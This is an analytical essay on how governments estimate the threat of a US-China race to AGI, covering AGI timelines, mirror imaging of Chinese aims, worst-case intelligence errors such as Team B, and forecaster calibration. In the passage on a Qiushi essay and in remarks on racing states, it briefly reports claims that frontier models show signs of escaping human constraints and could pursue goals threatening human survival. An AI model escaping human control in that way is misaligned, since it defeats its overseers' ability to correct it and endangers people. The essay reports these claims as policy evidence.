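An existing belief can also make a trivial fact look important. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former Pentagon official recalls seeing *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during Xi's New Year's speech in 2018. The official and his colleagues took it as "a very clear sign" of the stakes. But a leader who wanted AI mainly for hospitals and factories might well display the same book.

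The diffusion view can also lead to a high estimate of the threat. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month American lead in models can disappear if China is better at putting AI to military use. Someone who holds that view could put the chance of a decisive AGI at zero and still be very worried about China. The product measures only the threat that comes through AGI, so a low result doesn't rule out other threats.

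People with similar beliefs about AGI can still favor different policies. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI was a decisive strategic technology and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. The AI Futures Project also thinks AGI is close, but wants a pause because it believes companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

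Governments also mix the two approaches. By late 2026 the Trump administration, known for the diffusion view, was restricting chips much as a believer in imminent AGI would. In September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By late November, according to reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China and had halted shipments to four Southeast Asian countries after Washington tightened its limits.

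### Did 2026 settle how near AGI is?

The sceptical official's estimate of 0.1 may be out of date. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is making a clear mistake.

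This evidence makes a very low number hard to defend, but a wide range of values remains plausible. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the speedup varied from 1.1 to 2.9. A speedup of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also judged that growth in training compute could not explain the speedup, but 新智元 notes that the public version of the report omits the supporting evidence.

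The tests also favor tasks with clear goals and checkable results. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents try open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and a different result would considerably weaken their case.

Much of the dispute would remain even if the two officials fully agreed that AGI is near. If the sceptical official adopted the alarmed official's 0.7 and changed nothing else, the product would rise from 0.003 to 0.021. That is still a tenth of the alarmed official's estimate, and most of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about decisive advantage.

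### Does a small chance justify alarm?

Another objection is that even a probability of 0.003 is high enough to act on if national survival is at stake. By the rule given earlier for weighing misses against false alarms, the sceptical official should act if missing the threat would be more than about 330 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the alarmed official, the threshold is about four times.

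The objection succeeds for easy precautions. Even the sceptic should favor guarding model weights or opening a channel for talks with Beijing, because these steps require so little. More demanding measures are different, because a false alarm can itself be catastrophic. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* warns that the pursuit of AGI could trigger conflict instead of deterring it. Rendall and colleagues add that racing states may neglect safety and lose control of AI. If a race could end in war or loss of control, missing the threat may be far less than 330 times as bad as racing needlessly.

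Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, and a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) shows how widely informed people's estimates can differ. Dario Amodei has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades at 25 percent, while experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These estimates cover different events and dates, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

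### Why AGI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test within days. The debris proved that the bomb existed, though people could still argue about what it meant. CNAS warns that AGI, by contrast, may not emerge as a discrete or observable event.

Estimates differ partly because people disagree about what AGI means. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality." In a debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one forecaster defined AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and separately estimated how long employers would take to use it. Some researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived. An intelligence agency that reports a 40 percent chance of Chinese AGI by 2028 could therefore mean several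 different things, and its readers may not notice.

More precise definitions don't fully solve this. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which of two things a company would rather give up, for example its human engineers or its AI. Outsiders can't observe such a choice, and the company may never have to make it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but admitted it was unclear what finite length, if any, would mark the replacement of human coders. Similarly, Mowshowitz notes that AI self-improvement has no single starting moment.

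Without an agreed threshold for AGI, a government may mistake an impressive Chinese model for AGI, or dismiss a series of gradual advances because none of them looks like a breakthrough. The lack of a test also makes it easier for a rival to bluff.

Agencies can reduce the confusion by replacing "AGI" with specific abilities and dates. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. An agency could also ask its analysts what they expect of AI before asking them about China. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a survey on timelines and thresholds in which the Institute for Security and Technology has begun to collect such views from national security professionals. If analysts gave separate numerical estimates for the technology and for the rival, readers could see which one the analysts disagreed about.

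## Do analysts assume the rival wants what they want?

To estimate the threat from a race to AGI, each official in the earlier example had to judge how likely the rival was to make a full push for it. That depends on what the rival government wants, and direct evidence of this is usually scarce. Analysts may fill the gap by mirror imaging, which means assuming that the rival reasons as they would in its place and wants what they would want.

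India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence, even though the Hindu nationalist party that had just come to power had said openly that it wanted India to have nuclear weapons. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, concluded that American officials had expected the new government to "behave as we behave."

Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival shares one's own aims, is different from a mirror image, in which two countries hold matching hostile pictures of each other. After visiting the Soviet Union, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner wrote in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "a mirror image" of the American picture of them. Two countries can hold such pictures without either one projecting its own aims onto the other. Abbe (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, uses "mirror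 imaging" for both.

### Why analysts start from themselves

Analysts can always use their own minds as a model of a decision-maker. Abbe's review of psychological research suggests that people start from their own viewpoint and then adjust, often too little. In one experiment, a "director" told participants to move objects in a grid that included some objects the director couldn't see. Among the Americans, 65 percent asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, but only one Chinese participant did. A similar experiment found the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the difference between cultures is uncertain. Participants could also work out the director's view by looking at the grid, whereas analysts can't check a guess about Xi Jinping's intentions that way.

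The journalist Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument among people who discuss AI safety: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He has often heard people in the AI industry defend American strategy on such grounds right after saying they are not China experts.

Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports a more explicit example from an event in Washington. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not destabilized relations with China more. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American labs were saying about AI, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable." This inference works only if Xi believes the labs. If he doesn't, that may explain why AI has not destabilized relations more.

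### What the Chinese government says it wants

Many Americans describe AI competition with China as a race to AGI, and in 2024 a congressional commission proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to win it. The Wire China calls the idea of such a race "powerful, yet misleading." If the critics are right, Washington has wrongly assumed that Beijing shares its goal.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across manufacturing, health care, education and other sectors, and that AGI is not their goal. Their main recent AI initiative, AI Plus, aims to spread AI across these sectors and does not set AGI as a goal. The latest Five-Year Plan prioritizes "embodied AI," meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The plan does call for "extraordinary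 measures," but Chan says these focus on semiconductors. He compares China's chip program, not its AI program, to the Manhattan Project.

Xi spoke about AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's account of the speech never mentions AGI. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 nations.

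China's lack of a concerted move to centralize computing power is weaker evidence of Beijing's aims than it seems, because Chinese developers have less computing power to pool. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to these shortages and partly to policy. Even a government that wanted AGI might start by building a chip industry if it lacked chips.

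Some Chinese thinkers do argue for a different goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This is a Chinese version of the diffusion view, and a government that held it could consider itself ahead even if its best model trailed America's.

### A term that is easy to mistranslate

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general artificial intelligence." *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, traces the term to the researcher Pei Wang. His colleague Ben Goertzel, who popularized the English term, preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI."

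Chinese officials often use the term broadly. In his newsletter, High Capacity, Chan discusses Beijing city measures to promote the technology. They cover computing, data, models and applications, much as a plan for ordinary AI would, and do not describe a radical transformation of society. An American who always translates the term as "AGI" will mistake many documents that are not about human-level AI for AGI plans.

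CSET's researchers, who have studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, warn against making too much of such nuances. Their warning is consistent with Chan's observation if usage varies, so analysts have to check what each document proposes. A plan to build machines that match people across most mental tasks is a plan for AGI, even if it uses another term.

### What Chinese companies and scientists want

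The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want AGI. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building it. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal." The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that another company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

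Liang was speaking to investors, and founders may exaggerate their ambitions to attract money. But he was speaking in private, and many other companies state similar aims. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal and that other companies discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, on earnings calls. Chorzempa admits he is an outlier in taking these aims so seriously.

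Chinese scientists were working toward AGI before the current race began. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) discussed five theoretical paths to general AI and how to monitor China's progress. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. However, published papers don't reveal how much the leadership cares about achieving it.

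One Chinese approach to AI looks quite different from Silicon Valley's. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project that combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. In 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a state development zone announced plans for a general AI platform in Wuhan. CSET says the approach is now being tested there before a planned national rollout and has received little attention abroad.

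Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has. The United States has plenty of chips, and Americans tend to imagine a sudden leap driven by software. China has fewer chips but strong robotics suppliers, and Chinese researchers tend to imagine slower progress through machines in the physical world. Qian warns that each side may fail to recognize what the other is building.

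Mirror imaging can lead analysts to underestimate a rival's progress as well as overestimate it. An American analyst who correctly assumes that a rival wants AGI but looks only for huge training runs could miss progress toward it in a robotics laboratory.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. He or she also warned that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and could even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" in which it rapidly improves itself. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

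The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and Qing Yuan gives more space to problems such as deepfakes, attacks on power grids, export controls and developing countries' lack of computing power. As jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst," and the essay may express the journal's view without signaling a change in policy. But the sentence was deliberate. On November 27, *Qiushi*'s website repeated it in a shorter article, and a companion piece called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

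Qing Yuan's essay is good evidence that the idea of runaway AI has reached the party's official press, and it counts against the view that Beijing sees AI only as an industrial tool. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing is seeking AGI, because a person can believe in an intelligence explosion and want to prevent one. Qing Yuan proposes better safety technology and international cooperation, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, but does not call for slowing AI development. American readers who find a familiar phrase in the essay may wrongly assume that its author shares their other beliefs about AI, including that there is a race.

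### How far Washington is projecting

CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four described it best. It found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the guiding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become so.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state doesn't have to choose between spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI. The state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products. This is a fair objection to treating AI Plus as proof that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But the same division of labor would suit a government that mainly wanted better factories, so it doesn't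 establish that AGI is central.

The evidence is strong that leading Chinese companies want AGI and that state bodies support some research toward it. There is much less public evidence that Xi has made AGI as high a national priority as chips, and hardly any of a crash program to reach it first. Americans who say China is racing for AGI are right about some of its companies, but they are probably projecting when they say its government is in an American-style race.

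Public documents can't rule out a secret program, because a government hiding one would leave it out of its published plans. That is a good reason to keep looking at computing power, staff and spending, but not to assume that the program exists. An analyst who treats open talk of AGI as proof of a race and silence as proof of concealment will never find evidence against the belief that the rival is racing.

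### When a company's goal looks like a government's

In AI, analysts can especially easily mistake a company's goal for its government's, or the reverse, because company executives speak more freely about their aims than officials do. Chinese observers can make the same mistake.

| | Takes a company's goal for the government's | Takes the government's goal for the companies' |
|---|---|---|
| **American judging China** | Liang wants AGI, so Beijing must be racing for it | Beijing wants AI in factories, so Chinese labs won't attempt AGI |
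| **Chinese judging the United States** | OpenAI is building huge data centers to reach AGI, so that must be Washington's plan | Washington wants to export American AI, so American labs will put sales ahead of AGI |

The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying made the mistake in the lower left of the table. In an essay on the website China-US Focus, which also appears in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Lu calls Stargate the "cornerstone" of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. Stargate is a data center venture of OpenAI and other companies. President Biden signed the order on January 14, a week before the companies announced Stargate at the White House with President Trump. Lu treated one president's policy and a private project promoted by the next president as a single state strategy.

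Lu may have assumed that Washington directs its companies as Beijing often directs Chinese ones. But other explanations are possible. Trump's presence at the announcement made Stargate look official, and Jervis thought that people everywhere see their rivals as more centralized than they are. One essay can't show what caused Lu's error, or how common the error is among Chinese officials.

Other Chinese writers notice the divisions. Zhou Li, in a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading society, also presents Stargate as a government effort, but adds that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" even as the American military reportedly used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou sees this as a sign of deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI.

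Company and government goals can also converge. Zhou writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been discussing a plan under which leading AI companies would place about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle the government chooses. In China, the state could adopt Liang's goal if DeepSeek came close to achieving it. Analysts therefore need to track the two sets of goals separately and watch for signs of convergence, such as public money for a company's largest training runs or officials with authority over its research.

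### Expecting too much difference

Someone warned about mirror imaging may overcorrect and assume the Chinese think in a wholly different way. A careless reader of Abbe's monograph could make this mistake, since much of it describes differences between Western and East Asian thinking. In one study, Japanese participants reported 65 percent more details about animated scenes than Americans did. In another, Chinese participants were more likely to expect a trend to change direction, while Americans and Europeans expected it to continue.

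But Abbe also reports a comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 mental tasks that found very few differences. When American and British students guessed how Chinese students would rate various values, they overestimated the differences, especially the Chinese students' commitment to the group over the individual. American adults guessed more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student, so a little projection helped correct a stereotype in that experiment.

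In a survey about military activity in the South China Sea, most of the American respondents wanted both sides to reduce their activity but thought Chinese citizens preferred to escalate. Respondents who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different were more likely to see the Chinese as competitive and bent on dominance. This suggests that an analyst who comes to see China as more or less foreign can replace one error with the other.

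Abbe acknowledges that studies finding cultural differences are more likely to be published and that the Chinese participants were mostly from the more educated part of the population. Many of the studies used Japanese, Korean or Singaporean participants. Abbe still thinks cultural generalizations are a better starting point than pure projection. That may be true for an analyst who knows nothing else about a person, but averages among students are weak evidence about Xi or Liang, whose words and decisions are on record.

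The same caution applies to accounts of Chinese AI. Thompson sums up Sheehan's view by saying that China treats AI "almost polytheistically," as one of many technological bets, while Americans treat it as the center of their strategy. Sheehan was describing the political leadership, and the contrast doesn't fit Liang or Wu. Qian's explanation, that resources shape each side's vision, also competes with the cultural one. Qian's account suggests that many Chinese labs would start to work more like American ones if they got all the chips they wanted, whereas they would keep to their own approach if the difference is mainly cultural.

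### Why imagining the rival's view can backfire

The obvious remedy for mirror imaging is trying to see the world as the rival does, which psychologists call perspective taking. People who don't try may overlook how threatening they look to others. During a truce in Vietnam in 1967, American officials took North Vietnamese troops in the South as proof of Hanoi's aggressive intentions. The United States was sending in more troops and supplies at the same time, but the officials did not acknowledge that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about them.

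Abbe warns that perspective taking can make matters worse between rivals. In a 2016 study by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, American and Chinese participants both thought their own side acted defensively and the other side offensively. The researchers asked some participants to consider the other side's view first. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but made Chinese participants more inclined to escalate, because they saw conciliation as weakness. American opinion of China worsened after 2016, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese participants did.

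Perspective taking can also produce the wrong answer. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024) reports a survey experiment with 839 Americans on climate change and illegal immigration. Half said why they found one of these issues dangerous, and the other half tried to guess the reasons of people who were concerned about it. Guessers who considered the issue dangerous themselves did better than chance. Those who did not were right less often than chance, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones.

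These participants judged fellow citizens who had no reason to deceive them, so judging a foreign government is presumably harder. If the result carries over to AI, an American official who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy will have trouble understanding a Chinese official who fears it, however hard the American tries.

Abbe advises analysts to imagine the rival's perspective and to look for information that could prove their guess wrong. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. American officials could use it to ask their Chinese counterparts what they mean by 通用人工智能, how soon they expect it, and whether they would want China to build it first. The answers might not be candid, so analysts would have to compare them with what Beijing funds and builds.

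## When does planning for the worst case become an error?

An official who can't trust Beijing's answers about AGI may decide it is safest to assume the worst. There is a good argument for this. Suppose analysts see a 5 percent chance that a Chinese company will have a model within a year that can shut down power grids. If missing that threat would be 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, then under the rule given earlier, the government should act at any probability above about 2 percent. It should therefore strengthen the grid even though the threat is unlikely.

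Planners also have to start early, because defenses can take years to build and a government that waits until a threat is probable may have no time left. That can be a reason to prepare for a 5 percent risk, but not to raise the estimate to 30 percent.

### From a cautious policy to a distorted estimate

Suppose the analysts report 30 percent anyway, to make sure the grid defenses are funded. A second official uses their report to decide whether American developers should cut safety testing to stay ahead. Because cutting safety testing could cause a disaster, the official would do it only if the probability were above 25 percent. The honest figure supports only the grid defenses, but the inflated one supports both measures, so an exaggeration that seemed prudent when funding the grid could lead the official to take a reckless risk.

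American analysts of the Soviet Union often made this mistake. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's own history, that nobody directly asked whether American policy should address the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a question for policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes settled it themselves by leaning toward the worst plausible case. They believed that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than the country needed. Garthoff objects that they almost never considered that American reactions to their estimates might change Soviet plans.

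Analysts made worst-case estimates of Soviet strength for decades. From 1946 to 1952, they usually set these estimates one and a half to two years in the future, and they kept moving the date later. In August 1950, a CIA memorandum credited Moscow with 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. Garthoff also reports that in every year from 1978 through 1985, even the lowest figure in the estimated range of Soviet missile warheads was higher than the real number. If the ranges had reflected the analysts' uncertainty, some of them should have included the real number.

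### How cautious assumptions compound

Analysts can also exaggerate a threat when each of their assumptions looks reasonable. Suppose an analyst estimates the strength of a rival AI program by multiplying four inputs: its chips, the efficiency of its training methods, the talent of its staff and a correction for secret work. Each input is uncertain, so the analyst cautiously sets it at the 90th percentile, a figure that the analyst believes the true value has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

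The product of four inputs, each set at its 90th percentile, is far more extreme than any one of them. If the inputs are independent, equally uncertain and lognormal, their logarithms follow bell curves of the same width, and each 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of its curve. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the total is 4 × 1.28 = 5.12 single-input standard deviations above its middle. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √4 = 2 times that of one input. The total is therefore 5.12 / 2 = 2.56 of its own standard deviations above its middle, which puts the product at about the 99.5th percentile.

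If the 90th percentile of each input is twice its median, the results are as follows.

| Value used for each input | Product, compared with its median | Chance that the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The same | 50% |
| 74th percentile | 4 times | 10% |
| 90th percentile | 16 times | 0.5% |

A reader who sees four cautious assumptions will probably take the result for a cautious estimate, with perhaps a 10 percent chance of being too low. But the 90th percentile of the product is 4 times the median, so the analyst has overstated that percentile fourfold. The error grows as more inputs are multiplied, and with nine such inputs, the chance that the true value exceeds the estimate falls to about one in 17,000.

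The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but a determined government might buy more chips, recruit more scientists and hide more of its work all at once. If every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5 (in their logarithms), the product would lie near the 95th percentile, and if they were perfectly correlated it would stay at the 90th. Analysts who think the inputs rise together should say so and estimate how strongly they are correlated. They can then calculate the range of the product directly instead of choosing a cautious value for each input.

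### DeepSeek's chips

Worst-case estimates of rival AI programs are especially prone to error because so few of their inputs have been counted. American intelligence had a good count of Soviet missiles, as Podvig (2008) notes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, and argued mainly about their quality. Outsiders assessing a Chinese AI company have to estimate how many chips it has, as well as how good they are and how it uses them.

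The claim that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s shows how worst-case assumptions accumulate. It combined a high count with the assumption that every chip was an H100, although the reported total included three types of chip. To estimate what DeepSeek could train from that count, a reader would also have to assume that every chip was available for training rather than running models for customers, and that DeepSeek used the chips efficiently.

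Early in 2025, DeepSeek's efficiency also looked striking. The final training run for V3, the model behind R1, cost an estimated $5.6 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that buys 2.8 million chip-hours, which a fleet of 50,000 chips could supply in 56 hours. Anyone who accepted the most alarming reading of both figures would have had to conclude that DeepSeek could train a new V3 every 56 hours. It could not, because many of its chips were weaker and the $5.6 million left out the experiments that came before the final run.

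Outsiders can test how good a published model is, and its quality limits the combination of efficiency and chips that could have produced it. The more efficient DeepSeek's methods were, the fewer chips it needed to build R1. An analyst who assumes both extremely efficient methods and a huge number of chips describes a company that should have produced a much better model than R1. This check applies only to past models, so it is still reasonable to worry that an efficient company may acquire many more chips next year.

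### Team B

The best-known American experiment with a deliberately pessimistic estimate took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces and wanted outsiders to review the evidence. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. The CIA set up three outside panels, on missile accuracy, air defense and Soviet aims. "Team B" usually means the panel on aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

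Team B said in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members had been "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested. People who look for such a case will usually find one when the evidence is ambiguous. Team B had at most twelve weeks and did not try to assess whether Moscow could achieve those aims.

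Team B's main charge against the CIA was mirror imaging, or wrongly assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as Americans did, mainly as a way to deter attack. Team B thought Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's report is weakest in its treatment of missing evidence. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without relying on sound, but American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed some systems in secret.

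This reasoning is wrong because failing to find a system can never make a secret one more likely. Analysts are certain to find nothing if no system exists, but they might find one that does. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that there is a system, and thinks a search would have a 50 percent chance of missing it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 11 percent. If the system were perfectly concealed, it would stay at 20 percent. Heavy Soviet spending could justify a higher starting estimate, but a search that found nothing could not. Team B had a stronger argument when it objected that the official ten-year forecast gave Soviet success almost no chance.

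Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Garthoff puts the real number at 235. Team B also criticized the CIA for expecting the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, to remain a small program, and feared that Moscow could quickly convert shorter-range SS-20s into SS-16s. Moscow deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s.

Even the supposedly complacent American estimate before Team B overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Archival figures that Podvig published show that the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads typically missed by 650 to 700 meters, while the American consensus before Team B was about 470 meters. After 1976, analysts lowered their estimate to about 400 meters. For the improved versions that followed, they estimated 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners' own figure was 350 to 400.

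In 1981, American intelligence reported that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's Minuteman missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. He thinks Team B's challenge contributed to the shift in the estimates. Garthoff attributes the later increase in the estimates to Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 that seemed to go better than expected.

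Team B's defenders point to earlier mistakes in the other direction. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) argues that the CIA had persistently underestimated Soviet forces because its analysts projected American ideas onto Moscow. The record of the 1960s supports him. In 1964, analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. They had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Pipes also complains that critics attacked the panel's motives and hardly asked whether its conclusions were true. He quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who saw nothing wrong with a one-sided panel meant to explain why earlier estimates had been misleading. Moynihan said a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap.

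In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that outside review was legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms were valid. But it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome, and it recommended panels with a broader range of views. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart saw real value in worst-case analysis but did not want official estimates to rely mainly on it. He thought they should give the CIA director's best judgment of what was likely to happen.

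The underestimates of the 1960s were a good reason to question the CIA's assumptions in 1976, but not to replace them with the opposite ones, because the CIA had already begun to raise its estimates. Team B would have been more useful if it had assigned probabilities to its pessimistic interpretation and to the milder alternatives, and said what evidence would distinguish them.

### Reading a rival's aims from its capabilities

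Team B treated Soviet weapons and shelters as evidence of what Moscow wanted. For example, it called hardened command posts "clear evidence" of a desire to be able to fight a nuclear war. But a state that only wanted to retaliate would also need its commanders and missiles to survive an attack. Podvig's archival research suggests that Soviet leaders chose hardened silos for this reason.

Officials in Moscow drew the same inference. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together. Nearly all the former officials interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They said the Soviet Union relied on heavy land-based missiles because these were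 cheaper and because its geography was bad for submarines. Former officials have an interest in making their old policies look defensive, so their account is more convincing where documents support it, as they do for the silos.

Two recent critiques find worst-case thinking in American views of China. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, argue that American analysts focus on what China can do and then assume it has the largest possible ambitions. In their reading of official documents, Chinese leaders worry most about keeping the Communist Party in power and the country united. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* warns that worst-case descriptions let analysts avoid working out the limits of the Chinese threat. Analysts who assume that Beijing wants everything its forces could conceivably take have no reason to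 ask which risks it would refuse to run.

Focusing on capabilities can also make a rival look weaker than it is. When the Trump administration raised tariffs on China to 125 percent in April 2025, it expected China to give way because its economy depended so heavily on exports. China retaliated with tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, and the two sides later agreed to a truce. Scobell and He think the administration underestimated how much pain China's leaders would accept to avoid looking weak.

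Defenders of the capabilities approach reasonably reply that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A new leader can adopt new aims in a day, while a navy takes decades to build. A planner who relies on a rival's present goodwill may have nothing ready when it disappears. Official statements of intent can also be propaganda. Scobell and He suggest comparing what Beijing tells its own people with what it tells foreigners, but a careful government could mislead both audiences.

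The reply that intentions can change is at least as strong for AI, because computing centers are easy to repurpose. It justifies preparing for what China could do with its computing power, but it does not show that China plans to do it. If intentions change that easily, a large stock of chips is weak evidence of what a government will want in five years.

An analyst can report a rival's capabilities and intentions separately. For example, the analyst might estimate a 10 percent chance that China could train a model as strong as America's best by a certain date, then estimate the chance that Beijing would use such a model for a military attack if it had one. Policymakers could then prepare for a possible attack without believing that Beijing had already chosen to launch one.

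## How accurate are officials and experts when they judge foreign technology?

Separate estimates of a rival's capabilities and intentions help policymakers only if the probabilities are reliable. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. When well-calibrated analysts give many events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of those events happens.

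A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The score for one judgment is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores exactly 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by giving that answer every time.

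### How overconfident are officials?

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), the largest public test of this kind, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four defense colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

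When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 58 percent of the time. Each true statement in that group scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of about 0.35. Lower scores are better, so this is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. Saying 58 percent each time would have scored 0.24, so their overconfidence raised the average by about 0.10.

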